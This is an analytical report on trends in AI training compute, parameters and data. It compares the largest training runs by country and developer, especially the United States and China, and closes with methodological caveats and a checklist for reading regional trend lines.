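Growth in training compute can also be estimated by multiplying growth in spending by growth in operations per dollar. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) used about 2.6 times a year for spending and about 1.35 for operations per dollar, and got 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's dashboard now lists growth of 3.5 times a year in training costs and 1.49 in chip performance per dollar, which would give 5.2. This is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 5 for compute, but it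 confirms that figure only weakly, because Epoch AI calculates training costs from the same hardware data as compute.

### GPT-5 and whether growth has slowed

A newer model doesn't always use more compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes earlier GPT models as each roughly 100 times larger than its predecessor. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. Instead, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, the model immediately before it.

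Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this decrease to new reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models, which made post-training much more productive. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, with the new methods, a developer could cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. For illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

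OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training material and time, and competitors such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 doesn't imply that the company was using less compute overall.

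This substitution could only last a short time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months. After that, a developer can't multiply reasoning compute without multiplying the whole compute budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction seems to have been correct, as GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate of any model. But that estimate, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is only about what the old pattern implied for GPT-5.

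Because of the same substitution, training compute grew more slowly for the most capable models than for the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the trend for the largest models was about fivefold growth per year. Epoch AI's analysis put Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth above three times GPT-4's compute, but the model did not clearly beat its best competitors.

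It is harder to tell whether growth in training compute has slowed for the largest models. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) listed Grok 4 as the largest model in September 2025. Fourteen months after Grok 4's release, GPT-6 Astra used only 1.9 times as much compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have produced a more than sixfold increase. Chip sales also suggest a slowdown, as the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023.

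On the other hand, records have always come in jumps. In the 16 months after GPT-3, the largest language model grew only 2.8-fold, and then GPT-4 more than made up the difference. Growth rates measured over short periods are also very imprecise. When Epoch AI fitted a line to the 27 months before May 2024, it found growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. The largest developers are also still increasing their budgets quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that compute spending is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, though this includes running models for customers. There are no published figures for Anthropic's largest runs, so the real record may be higher than the known one. A slowdown since mid-2025 looks more likely than not, but one modest increase between two uncertain estimates is weak evidence for it.

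### Parameter counts stopped tracking the frontier

Parameters were once the easiest of the three quantities to follow, because researchers routinely published them. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compiles parameter counts for 238 notable models. The number of parameters doubled about every 39 months until 2018, then every 4.2 months from 2018 to 2022.

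That single line obscured an unusual gap in model sizes. Many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and a good number had more than 70 billion, but almost none fell in between. Sizes doubled every eight months below the gap but showed no trend above it. In simulations of steady growth with random variation, a gap this wide appeared only about once in 100,000 runs, or once in 50 when the simulation covered only language models.

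Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations for the gap. The first was that a single machine with 8 or 16 chips could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters, but a larger model had to be split across machines. That took considerable engineering work, and a developer who had done it might as well build something much bigger. The second was that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so anyone who wanted to beat it tended to aim for at least that size. The researchers expected the gap to close within a couple of years.

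After GPT-4, frontier language models seem to have shrunk. Parameter counts rose from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), but GPT-4o, released in 2024, probably had only around 200 billion. Erdil inferred this from speed and price, since a model with fewer parameters needs less computation for each token. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, which was released between the two. Erdil says the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but the estimated fall from GPT-4 is about a factor of nine.

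Most of the causes relate to the cost of running models. After ChatGPT became popular, developers had so many users that it paid to train a smaller model on more text. They also got better at distilling large models into small ones, and reasoning models made cheap, fast token generation more valuable. A separate cause was the Chinchilla scaling results, which showed that earlier models had too many parameters for their data.

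Erdil thought it about 80% likely that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4, but nobody outside the companies can check this. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis notes, for example, that OpenAI has not disclosed a parameter count for GPT-6 Astra. Without figures from the leading closed developers, there is no reliable growth rate for frontier models' parameter counts after 2022.

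### Training data

The data used to train language models has grown by a factor of 3.7 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. Its list runs from a 2010 model trained on 6.4 million words to Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Other recent entries include Meta's Llama 4 models at 30 trillion and Z.ai's GLM 4.5 at 23 trillion. The highest figure, 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, may be unreliable, because it is more than four times any other in the list and the smaller model OpenAI released on the same day is listed at only 23 trillion.

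As with compute, the rate for all language models probably overstates growth in the largest datasets. Many of the models from 2015 to 2019 were academic experiments on standard collections of about one or two million words. Such models mostly drop out of the list after 2020, which raises the average even if the largest datasets grow no faster. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Qwen3 in April 2025, dataset size rose nearly a hundredfold, or about 2.5 times a year. At the rate for all language models, 3.7 times a year, it would have risen more than 600-fold.

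A growth rate of about 2.5 times a year fits the compute trend fairly well. If compute grows 5 times a year and developers expand parameters and tokens equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, each should grow about 2.2 times a year (the square root of 5). In practice, data has often grown faster and parameters more slowly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3, using 2.3 times as many parameters and 52 times as many tokens.

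## Which countries and developers train the largest models?

American companies trained nearly all of the largest models that have a compute estimate, though the size of their lead depends mostly on how large a model must be to be counted. China is a clear second, and by one count it has produced more models than the United States above a much lower threshold. A few other countries have one or two very large models each.

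### Counts and shares by country

| What is counted | Total | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale models (over 10^23 FLOP), to September 2025 | 453 | 151 (33%) | 169 (37%) | 133 (29%), including 63 multinational |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 95 | 50 (53%) | 30 (32%) | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and UK 1 each |
| Models over 10^25 FLOP, to mid-2025 | 33 | 26 (79%) | 4 (12%) | France 2, Saudi Arabia 1 |
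| Combined compute of the 25 of those with an estimate | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 90% | 7% | 3% |

The first row comes from the data behind Epoch AI's chart of large-scale models. The chart appears to stack the countries, so each country's count is the difference between two neighbouring lines. The text next to the chart gives the United States over half of the models and China a quarter, with 45 for the European Union and 42 for the United Kingdom. These shares don't fit the data, because the United States would have only 214 of the 453 models (47%) even if every multinational model had an American developer. The text was probably written for an earlier version of the database.

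A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so developers other than the leading companies can afford one. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above that threshold, from 18 countries, and another 86 that might qualify. The number of models has since grown more than fivefold, but Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), last updated in August 2026, lists only 20 countries and territories. They include Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bulgaria and Finland, but not India.

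Stanford HAI's 2025 counts of notable models, 50 for the United States and 30 for China, will probably rise. Bett (2025), in *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024*, gave the 2024 counts as 40 for the United States, 15 for China and three for France. Stanford HAI now describes the 2025 counts as a decline from 2024, so the 2024 counts must have risen above 50 and 30 as Epoch AI added models it had missed. China's count at least doubled, so a recent year's figures are likely to understate China more than the United States.

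A national count can also depend on very few companies. OpenAI released 19 of the 95 notable models of 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. LG AI Research released four of South Korea's five.

The table's counts of models over 10^25 FLOP come from a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025, with Google's models counted as American. Epoch AI checked some developers more thoroughly than others. It reviewed all recent releases from seven developers that it knew had enough chips to train such models, and ByteDance was the only Chinese company among them. It looked for other developers' models mainly through benchmark leaderboards, two of which focused on China. It also identified 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The count of four Chinese models is therefore best read as a minimum.

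The shares of compute in the last row come from adding up the estimates on that list. They are rough because one model, xAI's Grok 3, makes up 37% of the total. Leaving out eight OpenAI and Google models that have no estimate makes the American share too low, while leaving out all models below 10^25 FLOP, which include most of China's large-scale models, makes it too high.

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* reaches a similar conclusion with a broader version of the same calculation. Using data from August 2026, it adds up the compute of all notable models for which an estimate exists, and finds that the United States and China together account for nearly all of it. Stanford HAI also finds that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but warns that it can't fully substantiate this for recent years because American developers have not reported their figures. The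 chips are somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### How analysts assign a model to a country

If researchers at Google in California and at the University of Toronto built a model together, Epoch AI's chart would put it in a separate "Multinational" category. Stanford HAI counts a model for every country where at least one author's institution is based, so it would count this one for both the United States and Canada. Our World in Data does much the same for large-scale models. Poleg would give each country half of the model's compute.

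Epoch AI assigns a multinational company's models to the country where the company has its headquarters. It acknowledges that this may understate the contribution of countries that have produced few large-scale models.

These rules matter most for the United Kingdom, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch AI's text counts 42 British large-scale models, but its chart data list only nine as purely British. The most likely explanation is that the 42 include Google DeepMind's models, most of which the chart puts in the multinational category. If so, counting the other 33 models as American would raise the United States' total from 151 to 184 and put it in first place, ahead of China's 169.

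The effect is just as large among the models over 10^25 FLOP. Six of the 26 models counted as American are versions of Gemini and Veo, which Google DeepMind makes. If these were counted as British, the United Kingdom would have six models instead of none and would rank second, ahead of China with four.

Stanford HAI treats Google DeepMind as essentially American in its figures for 2025. It lists 12 notable models from Google and only one from the United Kingdom, so at most one of Google's models was counted as British. The UK figure therefore badly understates the research done in London.

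Canada's count is highest when analysts assign models to countries by the authors' institutions, because a single co-author at a Canadian university is enough for a model to count fully as Canadian. Bett lists Canada, the United Kingdom and China among the major producers of notable models since 2003. If analysts go by headquarters instead, a model built entirely by an American company's Toronto office counts as American. Epoch AI's chart puts purely Canadian models under "Other".

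None of these rules depends on where the training happened. This makes no difference for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But if a developer rents chips abroad to train a model, the model still counts for the developer's home country.

### The largest known run of each developer

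The table lists each developer's model with the highest available compute estimate. A dash means the sources give no value.

| Developer | Country | Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | – |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | – |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
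| Meta | United States | Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (preview) | 5.2 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Google | United States / UK | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
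| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | March 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | – |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | – |
| Moonshot | China | – | – | – | – |
| Largest South Korean model | South Korea | – | – | – | – |
| Largest Japanese model | Japan | – | – | – | – |
| Largest Indian model | India | – | – | – | – |

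The GPT-6 Astra estimate is from Our World in Data, and the Grok 4 estimate is from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is a 6ND calculation. The other estimates and the confidence labels come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 work on models over 10^25 FLOP, which used different labels from those in its main database.

Several rows are out of date in ways that affect the ranking. Google's figure is for a 2023 model because Epoch AI had no estimates for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, though it thought both were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, given their benchmark results and Google DeepMind's computing resources. Google's largest run is very likely bigger than the one in the table.

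The Anthropic figure is little more than an informed guess. Epoch AI could roughly estimate the scale of Anthropic's Sonnet models and reasoned that Claude Opus 4 was larger. It put Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At 1.5 × 10^26, the model would rank above the Meta and Google models in the table. But none of the seven largest models in Our World in Data's December 2026 data is from Anthropic. Either Epoch AI has since dropped or lowered the estimate, or it now has higher ones for Meta and Google.

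The top Chinese estimate is also weak. Epoch AI apparently inferred the compute for GLM-4-Plus from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For all three of the individual Chinese models in the test, they were too high:

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
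| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |

The overestimates are consistent with Chinese developers getting better scores from the same compute, though they cover only three models. If the estimate for GLM-4-Plus is too high by a similar factor, ByteDance's Doubao-pro probably used more training compute.

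Alibaba's row probably understates its scale too. Stanford HAI's chart of American and Chinese training compute includes a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-Max, but doesn't print its compute figure.

The fairest comparison between the United States and China uses models from the same period. In mid-2025, the American model with the highest training compute estimate on Epoch AI's list was Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 13 times the estimate for China's GLM-4-Plus. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 26 times that for GLM-4-Plus, but GPT-6 Astra came out two years later, and the table has no Chinese model from 2025 or 2026.

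South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each have at least one model above 10^23 FLOP on Our World in Data's list, but none on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025, the largest model from each country therefore probably fell between those thresholds, with at most 1/46 of Grok 3's training compute. India had no known model above even 10^23 FLOP by August 2026, though a model with undisclosed training details could easily be missing from the data. Stanford HAI notes that more governments are pursuing "sovereign AI", or AI capacity of their own, but that advanced model development remains concentrated in a few countries.

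A country's largest training run can also mislead readers about its developers. By these estimates, the Saudi oil company Aramco used more than three times as much compute to train Metabrain as DeepSeek used for V3, and Mistral used more than six times as much for Mistral Large 2.

### Parameters and data give a different order

DeepSeek-V3 is also the clearest example of how the three measures can disagree. It is a mixture-of-experts model, while Llama 3.1 405B is dense.

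| | DeepSeek-V3 (China) | Llama 3.1 405B (United States) | Llama relative to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion | 0.6 times |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 times |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 times |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.5 times |

For DeepSeek-V3, the 6ND rule gives:

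6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The Chinese model, DeepSeek's V3, has many more total parameters than the American model, Llama, and the two were trained on almost the same amount of data. Llama used nearly 12 times as much compute, almost entirely because it has more active parameters. Adding the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built on V3, brings DeepSeek's total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, only about a tenth of Llama's.

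Which country leads also depends on the measure. China leads on data. The largest well-supported dataset in Epoch AI's list of language models is the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3, a fifth more than the 30 trillion Meta used for its Llama 4 models. The United States leads on parameters, by a factor of perhaps three. Stanford HAI gives Grok 4 about 3 trillion, while Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese developers are moving into the trillion-parameter range. (Zhipu is the former name of Z.ai.) The United States also led on compute in mid-2025, by a factor of about 13.

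Rankings by parameters or data also favour China simply because its developers publish these figures more often than the leading American ones do.

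## Are the regional trends robust?

China's largest training runs are smaller than America's, and the evidence suggests they have also grown more slowly. Estimates of how many years China is behind are much less reliable. No other region has enough large models to support a trend.

The main evidence on growth is Epoch AI's comparison of language models developed in China with those developed everywhere else, using its database as of 7 January 2025. A model counted as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in China. The other group therefore includes French and South Korean models, although American companies trained most of its largest models.

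### How Epoch AI fitted the two trends

Epoch AI used its full database instead of only the notable models, because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable. It started with 485 Chinese and 1,748 other models, then removed fine-tuned versions of existing models and two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Many of the models it started with must have lacked a compute figure, since only 1,429 models in the much larger database of late 2026 have one.

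Next, Epoch AI kept the models that ranked among the ten largest in their own group when they came out. A model that ranked fifth in 2020 stays in the sample even though later models have overtaken it. Epoch AI then narrowed the sample to models released since 2018 that handle language, alone or along with images and other material. Applying the filters in this order leaves out most language models from before 2020, whose rapid catching up would have inflated the growth rate. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

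Epoch AI then fitted lines to the logarithm of training compute. For each group it tried a single straight line and also two segments with different slopes, which either met at the breakpoint or had an upward jump between them. It tested a breakpoint in every month that left at least ten models on each side. Two segments will always fit at least as well as one, so it compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity. For a regression this is usually

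BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models and k the number of quantities fitted. Lower is better. With 49 models, each extra quantity adds ln(49) ≈ 3.9, so it has to cut the squared error by about 8% to be worth including. When two kinds of fit scored within 2 points of each other, Epoch AI chose the one that better predicted models left out of the fitting. If that was also nearly a tie, it chose the simpler one.

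The chosen fit for China had a breakpoint in October 2021, after which training compute grew by a factor of 2.9 a year. The fit for the rest of the world was a single line, with compute growing by a factor of 4.8 a year. At its own growth rate, China would have needed about two years to reach the level that the trend line for the rest of the world had reached in January 2025.

Epoch AI repeated the whole procedure, including the search for a breakpoint, on 1,000 bootstrap samples to get 90% intervals. The intervals therefore account for uncertainty about when the Chinese trend changed, but not for errors that affect many models in one group, such as missing figures for the largest American models.

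### How much the growth rates depend on the method

Epoch AI also reported results under other reasonable choices. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two growth rates, which shows how quickly the gap would widen.

| Method | China, growth per year | Elsewhere, growth per year | Gap widens per year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.9× | 4.8× | 66% |
| As few as five models per segment | 2.9× | 4.4× | 52% |
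| Only the largest model at each date | 3.1× | 4.2× | 35% |
| Lowest BIC, with no tie-break | 3.5× | 4.3× | 23% |

China grows more slowly in every row, but by widely varying amounts. Over three years, the gap would widen 4.5-fold under the main estimate and not quite double under the lowest-BIC estimate.

The lowest-BIC fits reduce the estimated lag from two years to a year and a half. They put an upward jump in the Chinese trend in April 2021 and a breakpoint in the other trend in December 2019. Epoch AI preferred its main estimate only because of the rules for near ties, so the data did not clearly favour growth of 2.9 times a year in China over 3.5 times.

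### Turning a gap into a lag

If compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^t in t years. The time needed to close a gap of a given ratio is therefore

lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth)

The table applies the formula to four gaps, using the growth rates from Epoch AI's main and lowest-BIC estimates.

| Gap in compute | At 2.9× a year | At 3.5× | At 4.3× | At 4.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
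| 3 times | 1.0 years | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 2.2 years | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 30 times | 3.2 years | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 4.3 years | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

A tenfold gap is thus a lag of 2.2 years or 1.5 years, depending on which country's growth rate is used. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The Substack writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a forward-looking gap from a backward-looking one. The forward-looking gap is how long the trailing country will take to reach the leader's present level, so it uses the trailing country's growth rate. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the trailing country's present level, so it uses the leader's rate. People usually mean the backward-looking gap, which doesn't require a forecast.

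Epoch AI's two-year lag is forward-looking. Inverting the formula gives a gap of about 8.4 times for two years at 2.9 times a year, and about 6.5 times for a year and a half at 3.5 times a year. The backward-looking lags for those gaps are 1.4 years (at 4.8 times a year) and 1.3 years (at 4.3). The two fits therefore give nearly the same estimate of how long before January 2025 the rest of the world was at China's level on that date. More than half of the difference between the two-year and year-and-a-half lags comes from different assumptions about China's future growth.

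A forward-looking lag of two years means that China would take two years to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will have moved on by then. If both growth rates in Epoch AI's main estimate continued, China would never catch up.

The lag is also sensitive to errors in the compute figures. If compute grows 2.9 times a year, a threefold error in the compute ratio changes the lag by about a year, and estimates for even leading models can change substantially. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but its data for comparing American and Chinese models now put it at 3.5 × 10^26. This revision reduces the ratio of Grok 3's compute to that of China's GLM-4-Plus from about 13 to 10, and the forward-looking lag from 2.4 years to 2.1.

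### Evidence since January 2025

Later evidence points the same way, though it is less systematic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) finds that the gap in training compute between the best American and Chinese models has grown, but not dramatically. It cautions against reading too much into this, because the best models aren't always trained with the most compute. Grok 3, Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro, for example, were probably inefficient for their size. There is less data on companies' total compute budgets, but Epoch AI's weak guess is that the gap in these has stayed about the same.

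Moonshot's Kimi models provide a more recent check. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. A year later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). If Moonshot used the same number of tokens as for K2, K3 took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it used 36 trillion, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, K3 took about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

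Moonshot's compute would then have grown 3.3- to 7.5-fold in a year. The largest known American run grew more slowly, by 1.9-fold in the 14 months from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. But even the higher figure for K3 is slightly below the 2024 estimate for Doubao-pro, so K3 probably didn't raise the Chinese record. The American record was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5 × 10^25 at the end of 2024 and has risen about 19-fold since.

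On these assumptions GPT-6 Astra used 42 to 97 times as much compute as K3. That probably overstates the national gap, because it compares the largest known American model with an open Chinese one, and ByteDance or Alibaba may well have trained a larger model without publishing the details. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, for instance, used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but labels the estimate "Speculative".

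Chinese developers also say they have far less computing power. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much. His estimate covers all computing, including experiments, and his position may give him reason to emphasise a shortage. Still, it is evidence that doesn't depend on Epoch AI's database.

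### Which way the errors push

Training compute estimates are missing more often for leading American models than for leading Chinese ones. Epoch AI's comparison data list compute as unknown for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but give estimates labelled "Confident" for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. This is because outsiders can use the 6ND rule to estimate compute for open models, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. Whether an estimate is available depends more on a model's openness than on the developer's nationality. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has a "Confident" estimate, while Alibaba's closed Qwen Plus has none.

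Missing American figures make the gap look smaller than it is. If the largest American run were twice the size of the largest known one, the true forward-looking lag would be about eight months longer, assuming growth of 2.9 times a year. Growing secrecy would also make the American trend line rise too slowly, because it would include the largest models from early years but not from recent ones. Epoch AI's January 2025 study reduced this problem by adding rough estimates for 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding them barely changed the result, which is some reassurance, though it doesn't cover models released since.

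Incomplete searching has the opposite effect, since an unrecorded large Chinese model makes China look further behind. The automated part of Epoch AI's search uses Google, which probably finds Chinese-language announcements less reliably than English ones. Language has long been a barrier. When the research organisation GovAI reviewed 26 large Chinese models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, it knew of no earlier in-depth analysis in English. Epoch AI has since made a particular effort to find Chinese models, and believes that few gaps remain among the largest.

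The effect on growth is harder to predict. If the database is missing more of the older Chinese models, the Chinese line starts too low and rises too fast. If it is mostly missing recent ones, which can take months to add, the line rises too slowly.

Charts that use only notable models are also biased towards Western ones. A model can qualify as notable by being the best at a task, for example, but usually only on a recognised benchmark, meaning one with at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three research groups, or a peer-reviewed publication. Citations and user numbers are also easier to document for models with an international audience. The bias affects counts of models more than the frontier, since any very large training run should qualify on cost alone.

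Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can distort either country's trend. They are too high for unusually efficient developers, as they were for the Chinese models in Epoch AI's test, so relying on them for China would probably make the gap look too small. They also tend to be too high for newer models, because training methods keep improving after the reference models come out. Epoch AI declined to use them for Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason. American developers disclose less, so their trend is more likely to include such estimates, and out-of-date reference models would make American growth look too fast.

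It's unclear what a country's compute figure should include when a model is distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models, and Epoch AI's newsletter notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Generating that many tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2. The larger omission is the compute Anthropic used to train Claude. Leaving it out is correct if the aim is to measure the compute a Chinese company had available. If the aim is to measure all the compute that contributed to its model, the Chinese figure is too low, and there's no agreed way to divide Claude's training compute among the models trained on its outputs.

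These errors don't fully cancel out. For the largest models, the most serious is probably the missing American figures, which would make the published gap too small. The finding that China is behind the United States is therefore reliable, but its slower growth is less certain, because several of the biases could change over time and all of Epoch AI's checks used the same database.

### Why other regions have no trend line

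Even worldwide data become unstable when analysts divide them too finely. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) summarised the training compute of notable models by year, using Epoch AI's data from February 2026. The growth rates below for the mean and maximum follow from their figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth to 2024 | Growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a compute figure | 65 | 48 | 37 | – | – |
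| Median FLOP | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 47.8× | 1.35× |
| Mean FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.0× | 6.5× |
| Maximum FLOP | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 0.8× | 13× |

The median grew by a factor of 48 in 2024 but only 1.35 in 2025, while the maximum fell in 2024 and then grew by a factor of 13 in 2025. Clancy and Naugle attribute the 2024 jump to the spread of large language models and use 1.35 as their growth factor. Their factor is far below the 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI estimates from longer trends, and it partly reflects which developers still published figures in 2025.

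A single country outside the United States and China has far fewer models than this. The uncertainty of a fitted growth rate depends on how many models there are, how many years they cover and how far they lie from the line. For models spread evenly over time, the standard error of the slope is roughly

standard error ≈ 3.5 × scatter / (years × √n)

with the scatter in orders of magnitude. Suppose that models typically lie about a factor of three from the line, which is a scatter of 0.5. With 50 models over six years, an estimate of 4 times a year has a 90% range of about 3.4 to 4.7. With five models over two years, the range is about 0.9 to 17, so the data couldn't even show whether compute was growing.

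Europe's largest known training runs illustrate the problem. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has two from Europe, Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. Mistral released them about five months apart, so a line through both gives growth of 4.7 times a year. But Epoch AI estimated the first figure from the reported training cost and a French cloud company's prices, and the second partly from benchmark scores. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of four, and growth could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 130 times a year. Both models also come from one company, so the line would mostly reflect its release schedule.

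The Gulf states have a similar problem, with Aramco's Metabrain as their only model on that list, and India has none. Ranking models within such a region doesn't help, because a "top ten" in a country with eight models includes all of them, however small.

South Korea comes closest to having a usable series, with five notable models in 2025, but LG developed four of them. Some of South Korea's newer models are also part of a government programme, which can set their size independently of any trend. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for the government's "Sovereign AI foundation model" project. The developers designed it around a fixed budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. At a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, this is roughly 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is close to Kimi K2's pretraining compute a year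 earlier, and about 1/340 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Trends in parameters or data wouldn't solve the problem. A.X K2 has more total parameters than its predecessor, A.X K1, because the developers increased the number of experts from 192 to 256. Both models use 33 billion parameters per token, so a chart of total parameters would show growth even if training compute had stayed the same. Token counts depend on how developers divide the text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens for a model designed partly for Korean, but its developers used a method that can put several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other methods they compared.

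### A checklist for reading a regional trend line

- **Find out which models count.** "Notable", "large-scale" and "top ten" samples can give very different growth rates. Check also whether the comparison group is the United States or everyone outside the country in question.
- **Count the models and the developers.** With 20 models over three years, a growth rate of 4 times a year still has a 90% range of about 2.5 to 6.5. If one company trained most of them, the line describes that company.
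- **Look for a breakpoint.** A growth rate "since 2021" may depend on where the analyst let the line bend, so see what happens with another date or a single line.
- **Ask whose largest models are missing.** Missing figures for the leader make the gap look too small, and missing models from the country behind make it look too large.
- **Check how analysts estimated the compute.** The trend should look much the same without estimates from benchmark scores, and without the single largest model.
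- **Ask for the ratio behind any lag.** A lag in years also depends on a growth rate, and the same tenfold gap can be a year and a half or more than two years.

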